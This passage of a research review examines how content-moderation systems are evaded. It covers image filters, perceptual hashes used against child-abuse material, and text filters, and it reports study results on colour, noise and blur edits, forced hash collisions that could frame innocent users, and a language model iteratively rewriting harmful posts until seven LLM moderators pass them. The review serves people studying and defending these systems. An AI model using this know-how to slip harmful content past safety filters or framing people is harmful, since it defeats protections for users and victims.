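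Unlike an impersonator, the sender must keep the content visible or readable to people. At an unattended door, an impersonator only has to fool the network, so the face can look unnatural, such as being purple. Random noise would pass most filters, but it would convey nothing to people. An attack success rate for a filter therefore means little unless the researchers also checked that people could still see or read the content.

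### Measuring whether a picture is still recognisable

Asking people to judge hundreds of thousands of altered pictures, many of them disturbing, would be slow and unpleasant. Researchers usually calculate a similarity score instead. The best-known score, structural similarity (SSIM), compares two pictures one small window at a time. For a window *x* in the original and the same window *y* in the altered picture,

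SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + *c*₁)(2σₓᵧ + *c*₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + *c*₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + *c*₂))

Here μ is a window's average brightness, σ² measures how much its brightness varies, and σₓᵧ measures how closely the light and dark parts of the two windows coincide. The small constants *c*₁ and *c*₂ prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1, and the picture's score is the average over all windows. A multi-scale version repeats the comparison on smaller and smaller copies of the picture.

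This score is a poor substitute for a human viewer's judgement. If an edit erases a prohibited detail that fills 2% of a picture, the average can still be about 0.98. An edit that affects every window can lower the score a lot without hiding anything. In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) severely degraded photographs of politicians and rated the results as low in quality, but could still easily recognise the people. The score also doesn't account for the sender's purpose. An advertiser needs a legible phone number, while a harasser may only need the victim to recognise herself.

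### Simple edits against three commercial services

In the largest recent test of image filters, *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) sent about 600,000 queries to moderation services that Amazon, Google and OpenAI offer to other businesses. They used seven simple edits, which changed the colours, blurred the picture or added noise. None required optimisation, a substitute model or any knowledge of the services. Some of the same researchers had found in the earlier study of 72 networks that simple edits often beat calculated ones when the attacker's network differed from the target.

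All three services received the same 1,000 pornographic images, a random sample from a public collection. The researchers first submitted each image unaltered and kept only those that the service flagged, so that the filter's ordinary misses would not count as successful edits. An edit succeeded if the service then allowed the edited image. The table shows the results for one fixed colour edit.

| Service | Images flagged before the edit | Of those, allowed after the edit | Attack success rate |
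|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 962 | 423 | 43.97% |
| OpenAI | 912 | 74 | 8.11% |
| Google | 985 | 62 | 6.29% |

The gap between Amazon and the other two services is far too large to be due to chance, but the gap between OpenAI and Google could be. Amazon's weakness was also specific to this edit. The other two fixed edits succeeded at most 3.12% of the time against Amazon and at most 4.17% against any service.

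The services report their results differently, so the researchers had to decide what counted as flagged. For Amazon, any warning label counted, so the 423 images had lost every label. For Google, an image counted as flagged only if the service rated it "likely" or "very likely" to be unsafe, so a drop to "possible" counted as a successful attack. A business that blocked everything rated "possible" might have caught some of the 62, but it would also have blocked more harmless pictures.

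OpenAI's service missed 88 of the 1,000 unedited images, and the edit added 74 misses. Some of the 88 may be labeling errors in the collection. Still, a sender who doesn't care which image gets through may find the filter's ordinary misses as useful as an edit.

Four of the seven edits have adjustable strength, and strong enough blur or noise will destroy any picture. Alecci and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the multi-scale similarity score and used the strongest version of each image that still met it. With the minimum at 0.6, one kind of noise got 45.53% of the flagged images past Amazon, 31.68% past Google and 30.37% past OpenAI. Without a minimum, in tests on OpenAI's service, each adjustable edit eventually worked on 86% to 100% of the images, though many of these may no longer have been recognisable.

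The researchers didn't apply the minimum to the fixed edits. Changing colours leaves outlines mostly intact, so people could probably still recognise the 423 images that got past Amazon. It is harder to know what a viewer would see in a noisy picture with a score of 0.6, because the researchers used the score instead of a panel of viewers.

### Differences between kinds of harmful content

Because OpenAI's service is free, the researchers also tested it on two more collections. From *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025), they used only the sexual, violent and self-harm categories, and the same fixed colour edit succeeded on 244 of 704 flagged images (34.66%). On a collection of internet memes, it succeeded on 287 of 1,337 (21.47%). Averaged over all the edits, self-harm images got past the filter most easily, followed by sexual content. Violence was the hardest category to get past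 the filter at most levels of similarity.

The difference between 8% and 35% may be due less to the subject of the pictures than to how close their scores were to the threshold. The service had flagged 91% of the images in the pornography test but only 23% of those from the benchmark, whose creators deliberately collected borderline cases. A picture that barely crossed the threshold needs only a small change to fall back below it.

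OpenAI's hate and harassment categories cover only text, according to its documentation. The service must therefore have flagged the 1,337 memes from the Hateful Memes collection for something else, such as violence or nudity, so the 21.47% is not a success rate for hateful images.

Alecci and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the three-way comparison to one collection, that they tested no openly available models, and that their conclusions apply only to the images, categories and edits they used. They also submitted files directly to the services, whereas a real platform may resize uploads, compare them with fingerprints of known material and send doubtful ones to human reviewers. The audit is strong evidence for premises 1 and 2, since simple edits made without inside knowledge worked on commercial products, but it only partly tested premise 3.

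### What five cloud services did in 2019

Li and colleagues had run a similar test seven years earlier on Alibaba, Amazon, Baidu, Google and Microsoft. They collected 100 images each of pornography, violence and politicians. Before any edits, the services flagged between 54 and 95 of the pornographic images. Of the three services that also screened for violence, Alibaba flagged 67 images in each category. Baidu flagged 95 pornographic images but only 32 violent ones, and Google flagged 90 and 30.

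Simple edits reached a success rate of 100% against every service. The researchers kept strengthening some edits until the picture passed, within a range they judged to leave it visible, so this rate is not directly comparable with the lower 2026 results. Without a similarity minimum, the 2026 results were nearly as high.

The 2019 study also tested methods that used the services' answers to decide what to alter next. One of them got 54% of the flagged pornographic images past Microsoft's filter, 34% past Baidu's and 19% past Alibaba's. The successful images all had a structural similarity to the originals above 0.9, so they looked much better than most of those with simple edits. The method needed at most 1,350 queries per image and often far fewer. A sender can get a cleaner image by accepting a lower success rate, but many have little reason to, because viewers may put up with odd colours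 or some noise.

One colour edit appears in both studies, which allows a rough comparison over time. Between 2019 and 2026, its success rate on pornographic images fell from 11% to 1.77% at Amazon and from 4% to 1.12% at Google. Both services also caught more unaltered images in 2026. This suggests progress, but the two studies used different pictures, and the 2019 rates represent only about nine images at Amazon and four at Google.

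Li and colleagues also tested whether smoothing a picture before the check would remove added noise. For pornographic images with one kind of noise, smoothing cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 8% at Amazon and 7% at Alibaba. At Google and Microsoft the rate stayed at 100%, although the attack needed heavier noise. Smoothing also raised the success rate of a colour edit at Alibaba from 0% to 22%.

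### Whether large multimodal models have helped

Most older filters are small classifiers trained on one or a few kinds of unsafe picture. Some newer ones use large multimodal models, which are general-purpose systems that take pictures and text and can answer questions about a picture. An operator can give such a model a written policy and ask whether a picture breaks it.

Before asking whether these models resist manipulation, it helps to know how well they do on ordinary pictures. Qu and colleagues compared five conventional classifiers with three multimodal models on 10,146 photographs and AI-generated pictures in 11 categories. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe pictures caught (recall, *R*) with the share of flags that are correct (precision, *P*):

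F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If a filter catches 80% of unsafe pictures and 90% of the pictures it flags are unsafe, its F1 score is about 0.85. The table compares the best conventional classifier in each category with GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that had the best overall results.

| Category | Best conventional classifier | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.785 | 0.847 |
| Shocking | 0.784 | 0.839 |
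| Violence | 0.648 | 0.738 |
| Self-harm | 0.483 | 0.590 |
| Hate | 0.533 | 0.423 |

These scores are useful for ranking filters, but they don't predict how often a real service's flags would be correct. About 40% of the benchmark's images were unsafe, compared with perhaps one in a thousand on a real service. The safe images were also unusually hard to tell from the unsafe ones because they came from the same searches.

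GPT-4V missed 14.4% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 42.5% of safe ones. The best conventional classifier missed 30.6% and wrongly flagged 16.6%. GPT-4V's F1 score was lower because of its false alarms. Fifty-eight hateful images got past both systems, including some with well-known neo-Nazi symbols.

The main advantage of the multimodal model GPT-4V over small classifiers seems to be that it copes better with unfamiliar images. Across six image collections, GPT-4V had an F1 of 0.830, while a combination of two small classifiers had 0.823. But each small classifier had been trained on one of those collections. On collections that were new to them, the small classifiers scored 0.74, while GPT-4V still scored 0.83.

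Qu and colleagues then attacked the classifiers whose internals they could access, which excluded GPT-4V. They changed each pixel by at most 0.01, as in the earlier linear classifier example. Random noise of that size had little effect, and every system still classified at least 94.5% of the pictures correctly. Under attacks using projected gradient descent, the five conventional classifiers got at most 0.3% right. Two open multimodal models, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, still got 71.2% and 47.2% of real photographs right.

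The difference is clear, but these figures are upper limits, as accuracy under attack always is. The researchers allowed 100 steps against every system, and an attack with more steps, or one designed for multimodal models, might lower them further. After the researchers trained LLaVA further on their own benchmark, its average accuracy under four kinds of noise rose from about 0.7 to 0.952, or 0.912 on pictures from another collection.

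Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe three weaknesses of multimodal models in *VMODA*. The models may overlook a small prohibited detail while describing the whole scene, miss a meaning that the picture only implies, or refuse to assess a picture because their safety training discourages them from discussing such material. The effect of a refusal depends on how the operator treats it. Qu and colleagues counted every refusal as "unsafe", but a service that blocks a picture only when the model clearly reports a violation would let the picture through.

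The 2026 audit doesn't settle whether multimodal models resist simple edits better. OpenAI says it built its moderation service on GPT-4o, a multimodal model. The service did much better than Amazon's and about as well as Google's against the colour edit in the first table, but worst of the three against another colour edit. Amazon and Google don't disclose enough about their designs for anyone to attribute these differences to the type of model. A fairer test would compare one company's old and new filters on the same pictures, with thresholds that give both the same false-alarm rate.

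### What the filter reads and what the viewer sees

A filter rarely examines exactly what appears on a user's screen. It may shrink the picture, ignore some of the information in the file or check only a few frames of a video, while the user's phone processes the same file differently. High-dynamic-range images can store more than one version of a picture, and *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) showed that a filter may check a harmless version while the viewer sees a prohibited one.

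In such a case, the classifier can correctly label everything it receives, so a more accurate classifier won't help. The service has to check the same version that users will see.

A person recognises nudity in a painting as easily as in a photograph, but a classifier trained only on photographs may not. Qu and colleagues found that one filter's F1 score for sexual content fell from 0.833 on real photographs to 0.727 on AI-generated pictures, and that artistic style was one likely reason. Nobody had altered these pictures to fool a filter, so people who make pictures with AI may get past some filters without trying.

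### Text filters

Text filters have the same weakness. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested seven hate-speech detectors and Perspective, Google's tool for scoring how "toxic" a text is. They misspelt words, changed the spacing and added harmless words, while keeping the meaning clear to a reader. Combining two of these edits completely defeated every detector that worked with whole words. These detectors treat a misspelt word as unknown, so they lose the evidence it provided. Detectors that worked with short runs of letters resisted better, because most of those runs survive a misspelling. The combination also substantially lowered Perspective's scores, and adversarial training only partly solved the problem.

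The same detectors made many errors on unaltered text. None did well on any dataset other than the one it was trained on. Adding a swear word to "I love you" raised Perspective's toxicity score from 0.02 to 0.77.

A detector can also appear robust in a test if it has merely learned to treat odd spelling as suspicious. *ContiGuard* (2026), which presents a method for updating toxicity detectors as evasion tactics change, guards against this by altering harmless texts in the same way as toxic ones. Three students rated whether a sample of the altered texts had kept their meaning.

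Large language models understand misspellings and slang far better than the detectors of 2018, but they are still vulnerable to a sender who keeps rewriting. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) started with 5,002 harmful texts that moderation on Chinese platforms had missed until users reported them. They sorted the texts into 229 groups with similar meanings and disguises. For each group, a language model wrote new versions for up to twelve rounds, revising its strategy based on which ones the filter had blocked. A rewrite counted as a success only if the filter allowed it and a language model judged its harmful meaning still recognisable.

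After twelve rounds, an average of 80.3% of the rewrites succeeded against seven leading language models acting as moderators. The rates ranged from 73.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88.8% for GLM 5.1. Abusive messages were the hardest to get through, averaging 62.5%, while sexual content succeeded 91.7% of the time. The average for six smaller open models was 91.2%. Extra training on real moderation data lowered the success rate from 92.2% to 89.1% for one of these smaller models and slightly raised it for two others.

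The reliability of the 80.3% figure depends on the model that judged whether the meaning had survived. When people checked a sample of rewrites that had passed the filter, they agreed with 83.8% of the judge's positive verdicts. If that rate held for all the results, people would confirm about 67% of the rewrites as successes. But the judge also rejected some rewrites that people could still understand. Jian and colleagues report that most of its errors were of this kind, so they consider their success rates conservative.

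Each starting text had already fooled at least one platform's filter, so the task looks easier than it would be for a typical sender. Written Chinese may also offer more ways to disguise a word than English does, since many characters sound alike or can be split into parts. And the success rates don't account for false alarms.

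## Matching uploads against known illegal images

Services rely on fingerprint matching to find known images of child sexual abuse. It recognises copies of listed pictures. Someone who wants to share a particular listed picture undetected has to alter it, because they can't switch to another picture as a spammer can.

The matcher compares two perceptual hashes by counting the positions at which they differ, a number called the Hamming distance. For example, 10110010 and 10100011 differ in the fourth and eighth positions, so their distance is 2, or 0.25 when divided by their length of 8. The threshold is the largest distance that still counts as a match.

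### Three hashes, one of them from a neural network

The three best-known hashes are Microsoft's PhotoDNA, Meta's PDQ and Apple's NeuralHash. Only NeuralHash uses a neural network, according to *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a report by the British communications regulator Ofcom. PhotoDNA divides a picture into squares and records how sharply the brightness changes in each. PDQ shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 grey pixels and measures the strength of 256 broad wave patterns of light and dark. Each measurement gives one bit of the hash, which is 1 if the measurement is above the median and 0 otherwise.

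Worries about deep learning therefore apply directly only to NeuralHash. People can still fool the other two, because any hash that changes gradually with the picture can be pushed past the matching threshold. PDQ's wave measurements are weighted sums of pixel values, so many tiny changes can add up, just as they do in a linear classifier.

NeuralHash starts much like a face login. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe a network that turns a picture of 360 by 360 pixels into a template *z* of 128 numbers. A fixed table then supplies 96 further lists of numbers, *b*₁ to *b*₉₆, and each list sets one bit of the hash:

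bit *i* = 1 if *b*ᵢ·*z* > 0, and 0 otherwise

If the lists point in random directions, the hashes of two templates at an angle of θ degrees will differ in about θ/180 of their bits. The customer's two face templates in the earlier example had a similarity of 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, so their 96-bit hashes would differ in about 9 positions. The stranger's similarity of 0.48 corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees, so the hashes would differ in about 33 positions.

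In August 2021 Apple announced that its devices would use NeuralHash to check photographs being uploaded to iCloud. Apple postponed the plan that September after security researchers and privacy groups objected, and in December 2022 it confirmed that it had dropped the plan. Results about NeuralHash therefore concern a design that Apple never used for this purpose. The other two hashes, PhotoDNA and PDQ, are in use. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 70 companies use PhotoDNA. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) notes that PDQ is part of industry programmes for sharing hashes.

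### The case that hashes are easy to evade

*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) tested PDQ and four simpler hashes, but not PhotoDNA or NeuralHash. Its black-box attacker could obtain the hash of any picture but did not know how the software computed it. The often-quoted success rate of over 99.9% comes from ten runs of 1,000 pictures each, in which the attack failed on a single picture, for one of the simpler hashes.

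An attack counted as successful if the altered picture's hash differed from the original's by more than a set threshold. For PDQ, the researchers used thresholds of 70, 85 and 90 bits. Meta's documentation recommends treating hashes as a match if they differ by 31 bits or fewer, so a successful attack by this measure would also evade a service using Meta's recommended threshold, by a wide margin.

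The 99.9% figure covers attacks with no fixed limit on visible damage. At the 90-bit threshold, 73.4% of the pictures attacked under PDQ needed an average change of no more than 0.10 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Jain and colleagues call such changes imperceptible. That seems generous, since 0.10 is about 25 brightness steps, though smooth changes are harder to notice than grain.

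Struppek and colleagues extracted NeuralHash from a Mac, which gave them access to its internals, and then attacked it. They changed the hashes of all 10,000 pictures they tested. Changing a single bit counted as success, and it would be enough to prevent a match because Apple's design compared encrypted hashes and required them to be identical. When the researchers required more than half the bits to change, they still succeeded every time, and the altered pictures had an average structural similarity of 0.96 to the originals.

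### The case that hashes are robust, and what counts as success

Madden and colleagues argue that such studies gave the attacker too much freedom. They tried six attack methods on all three hashes, without access to the hashes' internals. They used 100 pictures, allowed at most 5,000 queries per picture and kept the average change per pixel below 0.1. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed at least 30% of the hash's bits, and also reported results for other distances. The table gives the highest success rate of any method.

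| Hash | At least 10% of bits changed | At least 20% | At least 30% | At least 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA (1,152 bits) | 100% | 100% | 92% | 1% |
| NeuralHash (96 bits) | 99% | 77% | 28% | 0% |
| PDQ (256 bits) | 64% | 10% | 1% | 0% |

They conclude overall that all three hashes show "notable robustness". Their figure of 92% for PhotoDNA contradicts this, and in an appendix they limit the claim to "some" hashes, such as PDQ and NeuralHash.

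Counting changed bits may exaggerate the distance between two PhotoDNA hashes. Each hash's 1,152 bits encode 144 numbers from 0 to 255, and in ordinary binary notation a step from 127 to 128 changes all eight bits. In a separate test by Madden and colleagues, resizing pictures changed at least 10% of the bits in 99% of PhotoDNA hashes, compared with 27% of PDQ hashes. The 92% figure for PhotoDNA suggests a weakness, but it doesn't measure the share of pictures that would escape a real service, which may use a different threshold and distance measure.

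The 1% success rate for attacks on PDQ depends on the requirement that an attack change 30% of the hash's bits. Madden and colleagues chose that figure because most pairs of unrelated pictures differ by more than 30%, but evasion doesn't require so large a change. Thirty per cent of PDQ's 256 bits is about 77 bits, while a service with a threshold of 31 would miss a copy that differed in 32. A picture 40 bits from the original would get past that service, although the researchers would count it as a failed attack.

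On such a service, PDQ's success rate would be between 64% (for 26 bits) and 10% (for 52 bits), and probably closer to 64%. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on 100 pictures, but it is well above 1%.

For the opposite attack, making an innocent picture match a listed one, the same researchers required the hashes to differ in less than 10% of their bits. A picture whose hash differed by between 26 and 76 bits therefore counted as neither an escape nor a match, but a real service has to decide whether each picture matches.

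The limit on queries also matters. Jain and colleagues allowed up to 8 million queries per picture, and most pictures needed a few hundred rounds of 800. Madden and colleagues allowed only 5,000 queries, at least thirty or forty times fewer than most of those pictures needed, partly because their software was slow. A limit makes sense if the hash runs only on a company's servers, but a server would normally not return the hash, which both groups' attackers could see. The limit is least realistic for PDQ, the hash that did best under it. Meta released PDQ publicly in 2019, as described in Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), so anyone can compute as many PDQ hashes as they like on their own computer.

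Madden and colleagues show that evading PDQ takes more work, or more visible damage to the image, than one would expect from the 99.9% figure, but they don't show that a service using the recommended threshold is safe from a patient attacker with a home computer.

Ordinary edits may be enough to prevent a match, even without calculated changes. In tests on 1,000 pictures, Madden and colleagues found that compression and resizing never changed as much as 30% of the bits in any of the three hashes, but two other common edits often did. Struppek and colleagues found similar gaps in NeuralHash with nearly 1.3 million pictures. Even moderate compression changed about two of its 96 bits (2%), so a rule that requires identical hashes would probably miss many copies of a listed picture that were re-saved with no intent to evade detection. Part of this problem is specific to Apple's network. *Provenance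 Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) reports that a newer neural hash, DinoHash, withstood ordinary edits much better than NeuralHash on a million pictures.

### Why services don't simply loosen the threshold

A looser threshold also flags more innocent pictures. Jain and colleagues estimated how many PDQ would flag with a list of 100,000 pictures. They assumed a messaging service that carries 4.5 billion images a day, as WhatsApp did in 2017.

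| PDQ threshold | Innocent pictures flagged per day | Share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 70 bits | About 1 million | 0.02% |
| 85 bits | About 130 million | 3% |
| 90 bits | About 1.6 billion | 36% |

A service that uses a 31-bit threshold would flag far fewer uploads, but these figures show how quickly errors multiply and that real hashes aren't random. If every bit were a coin toss, a 70-bit threshold and a list of 100,000 would produce a false match for about 1 in 80 million uploads. The measured rate was about 1 in 5,000, because photographs share features such as bright skies, and perhaps also because the collection still contained some duplicates.

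Adding altered copies to the list doesn't help much either. Jain and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures and found that the distance between the versions' hashes was about the same as the threshold for a match. Listing one version would therefore often fail to catch another.

The longer the list of known images, the more false matches each upload produces at a given setting. Kazempourradi and colleagues compared 35 fingerprinting methods for images, sound and video. At a false match rate of 1 in 10 million comparisons, the best image methods recognised 75.5% of copies that had been altered in a range of ways. According to Jain and colleagues, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children has reported a list of 47.2 million hashes, or fingerprints. At the same false match rate, an innocent upload checked against that list would produce nearly five false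 matches on average, so a service would need a much stricter setting and would miss more copies.

### A defence from 2026

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight hashes based on deep networks. Without a defence, attackers with full access evaded them 98.6% of the time on average, and black-box attackers 20.6% of the time. The paper's defence cut these rates to 11.8% and 1.3%, even though the attackers with full access knew about it and adapted to it.

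The defence has two parts. Before anyone publishes a picture, the platform changes it slightly to move it away from the hash's weak spots. When someone later uploads a possible copy, the platform repeatedly adds random noise to both pictures and compares them, then uses the majority result. The noise makes an attacker's carefully tuned change less likely to work.

This suits a photographer who wants to protect new work much better than it suits abuse material, because the listed pictures are already in circulation and it is too late to treat them before publication. The noisy comparison also starts from the reference picture, but most services hold only its hash. A service could obtain hashes of many noisy versions from an organisation that lawfully holds the original, but the figures of 11.8% and 1.3% are for both parts of the defence together, so they don't show how well the noisy comparison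 works alone.

Sun and colleagues also prove that no change smaller than about 0.3 can reverse a match, where the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. For a colour picture of 360 by 360 pixels with values from 0 to 1, that allows an average change of about 0.0005 per value, or an eighth of one brightness step. The proof does not cover larger changes, and most attackers would not need to keep theirs nearly this small.

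### Innocent pictures made to match

A false match can harm an innocent person. Some false matches occur naturally, and Ofcom reproduces two unaltered, quite different pictures with the same NeuralHash. An attacker can also alter a harmless picture until its hash matches that of a known illegal image, then send it to someone they want to frame. The recipient sees nothing unusual but may lose an account or be reported to the police. Attackers could also overwhelm the reviewers by sending such pictures to many people.

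With full access to NeuralHash, Struppek and colleagues forced an exact match in about 90% of 10,000 pictures. They used hashes of more than 20,000 dog photographs as a stand-in for the secret list and altered each picture to match the closest hash. Some of the altered pictures had visible patches of colour. Madden and colleagues, without that access, failed to force a match on any of the three hashes, even when up to 10% of the bits could differ. The two results are compatible because Struppek's team could compute exactly how each pixel affected the hash, while Madden's team had 5,000 guesses.

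Apple planned several safeguards. It would learn nothing about an account's matches until there were about 30. It would then check those pictures on its servers with a second hash that it kept private, and finally have a person look at them. An attacker could not tune pictures to the private hash. Suppose 90% of forged pictures match the public hash and 1% of those also match the private one. Only 0.9% would pass both, so it would take about 3,300 forgeries on the victim's account to produce 30 that reached a reviewer. The 1% is invented. Nobody outside Apple could test the true figure, which could be higher if both hashes had learned similar features.

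Requiring an image to match two hashes does not make evasion harder, because a sender needs to get past only one of them. A service could instead accept a match on either hash, which would make evasion harder but would also make it easier to frame someone.

A human reviewer would immediately clear a photograph of a dog. Legal sexual images of adults would be harder to judge, especially if the reviewer saw only a small version. Even when the reviewer clears an innocent user, a stranger has looked at that user's private pictures.

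### When the matcher runs on the user's own device

Companies and governments became interested in scanning on devices because end-to-end encryption prevents a messaging service from reading what its users send. The phone can compute a hash before it encrypts the picture. Scanning on the phone also gives the user a copy of the matcher.

When an uploader tests pictures on a company's server, the company can see the failed attempts and block the account or change its own settings. If the matching runs on a phone, the uploader can compute hashes in private and send only the picture that passes. Ofcom considers attacks on matchers in users' devices considerably harder to counter, both for this reason and because people can take the software apart. Access to the network can also make an attack much more successful. The strongest black-box attack on NeuralHash changed at least 30% of the hash's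 bits in 28% of cases, whereas Struppek and colleagues, who had access to the network, did so every time, though the two groups used different versions. Scanning on the device therefore gives attackers much of the inside knowledge that premise 2 assumes they lack.

Hiding the list of hashes is easier than hiding the network, and Apple planned to store the list on devices only in encrypted form. Encryption protects the list from attackers but also prevents users from checking what is on it. Struppek and colleagues warn that a government could add political images to the list, or could alter popular protest pictures to match existing entries and then see whose devices report them. Ofcom describes a similar dilemma about the hash function, since secrecy makes it harder to attack, while public scrutiny could reveal its errors and make people more willing to accept it.

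Ofcom also noted in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated these attacks only in research settings, and that there was little evidence on how well they would work at scale against real services.

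## What real attackers do to filters, and whether they need adversarial machine learning

Phishers and illicit advertisers have to show their pages and pictures to the public, so researchers can collect this material. This makes premise 4 easier to test for filters than for face checks, where most of the evidence comes from police and vendors.

### The sceptics' case

In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022), written partly by researchers at Meta and the security firm Norton, argued that criminals were using much simpler methods. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.

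Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose whichever working method takes the least effort, and guessing takes little. They cite Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who wrote that calculating an adversarial example takes less effort than building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common. He also asked why a firm should prioritize this threat when so many more common attacks already get past its detectors.

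In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past detectors they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Apruzzese and colleagues report that both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes in queries, which would favour the winners' method even though they were slower. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences that leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

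### A month of doubtful phishing pages

A phishing page imitates a well-known company's website to collect passwords. A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its commercial detector, which uses deep learning to judge whether a page looks like a known brand's. In July 2022, some 9,000 pages scored too close to the detector's threshold for a clear result, so the company passed them to human analysts.

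Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. They then examined a small part of the rest, and their project page has screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages. Attackers had visibly changed the elements that identify a brand, such as by blurring or stretching logos, writing a company name in a different style, or putting a pattern behind the page. Apruzzese and colleagues say these techniques have been known for decades, and they found no evidence that anyone had used gradients to make the pages.

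Later accounts say the 100 pages bypassed the detector, which is slightly too strong. A page referred to an analyst has avoided automatic blocking but hasn't yet got past the system. The researchers also chose the pages from one company's data for one month, so the collection shows which tactics phishers used but not how common each is on the web.

### Whether people still fall for altered pages

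A phishing page has to fool a person after it gets past the filter. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed 470 people screenshots of 15 websites each, seven of them genuine, and asked them to judge which were phishing. Half the participants saw ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw four pages that the researchers had altered to evade their own detector and four from the collection of 100.

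Three of the four laboratory alterations left the pages about as deceptive as ordinary phishing. The exception was adding spelling mistakes, which people noticed more than a new background picture, even though the picture changed far more of the page. People recognised the real evasive pages as phishing more easily than the ordinary phishing pages. Those who said they often visited a brand's website were worse at spotting fakes of it, perhaps because they were overconfident.

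The comparison with real pages is imperfect because the ordinary pages came from a dataset released in 2018 and covered 15 brands, while the evasive ones dated from 2022 and covered eight. Some of the difference may therefore come from the phishers' general carelessness rather than their evasion tactics. The researchers also told participants to expect phishing, so people would probably catch fewer fakes of either kind in daily life.

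A phisher can gain from altering a page even if the change makes it less convincing, because the altered page may be more likely to pass the filter. As an invented example, suppose 2% of ordinary pages pass and fool half the people who see them, while 40% of crudely altered pages pass and fool 30%. If the phisher makes 1,000 pages of each kind and each page that passes reaches one person, the ordinary pages fool ten people and the altered ones fool 120.

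### Altered pictures on Chinese social media

The best direct evidence that criminals alter pictures to evade filters comes from Yuan, Tang and colleagues' *Stealthy Porn* (2019). In 2018 they collected 4,042,698 images from the Chinese forum site Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblogging service Sina Weibo, looking for distorted pornographic pictures that carried an advertiser's contact details.

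Their software kept images with text or a QR code, located any people in them, and ran a classifier on each person separately, which reduced the effect of noise elsewhere in the picture. It then submitted the remaining images to four widely used detectors and kept those that at least one of them missed. This left 4,353 images, about one in every 930 collected.

In a trial on 500 hand-labelled images, the software found 85% of the advertisements, and 91% of its reports were correct. But it wrongly reported 21 of the 250 images that weren't advertisements. At that rate it would have produced about 340,000 false alarms on the full collection. Either the trial images must have been harder than usual, or the researchers must have removed false alarms afterwards, which would fit their description of the images as "confirmed".

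Noise was the most common distortion, appearing in 48.9% of the images, followed by covering part of the picture (34.8%), rotation (24.9%) and blur (19.0%). Nearly a fifth of the images combined three or more kinds of distortion. The advertisers also disguised their contact details with slang and emojis. An open-source scanner could not read 595 of 1,430 QR codes that still worked in WeChat, the app that customers would use.

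Clarifai's detector caught 28.5% of the distorted pornographic images, Google's about 30%, Baidu's 35.5% and an open model from Yahoo 39.7%. All four missed the same 35.6%. These rates understate how well the detectors do on such images in general, because the collection left out every image that all four had caught.

The advertisers behind the images relied on volume. One campaign used 1,325 images and 1,314 accounts over three months to advertise at least seven sex apps, and 1,238 of the images were variants of one picture. Some advertisers posted from ordinary users' hijacked accounts. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, so the advertisers needed a steady supply of accounts as well as pictures.

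Yuan, Tang and colleagues also searched for pictures with almost imperceptible changes that had fooled all four detectors, but found none. To check that their software could have found such pictures, they generated 200 adversarial examples against Yahoo's model, which missed all of them. Their software caught 196. They concluded that the criminals probably used a fixed set of distortions rather than gradients.

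The problem may be much smaller outside China. A quick search of 80,000 Twitter images found only six such advertisements. The researchers attribute the difference to strict Chinese censorship, which gives advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures.

### Logos in real phishing pages

A much larger phishing study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), supports the sceptics' view of what works. It tested research detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages reported between July 2021 and July 2023. The researchers then reviewed 6,000 missed pages by hand, 1,000 for each of six detectors.

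Phishpedia is a detector that compares logos with a reference list. Of its 1,000 missed pages, 736 had a visible difference. The logo was outdated in 194 cases, had a different background in 157, and was missing in 88. Ji and colleagues list all of these as evasion strategies, but an old logo may only mean that the phisher copied an old page. The detector fails either way, but only a deliberate change is evidence of what attackers do to filters.

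The other 264 pages had logos that looked much like the real ones. Ji and colleagues examined 206 of these more closely, and 190 scored between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83. They write that this "could indicate" adversarial manipulation. This is weak evidence, because a good copy that the detector misses must score below the threshold, and there is no reason to expect it to score far below. Ordinary differences in size or image quality could produce the same scores.

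The researchers also compared visible edits with calculated ones. They took screenshots of 110 brands' websites, changed the logos and paired the pictures with misspelt web addresses, so a perfect detector would flag every page. The table shows the share of pages that each of two detectors flagged.

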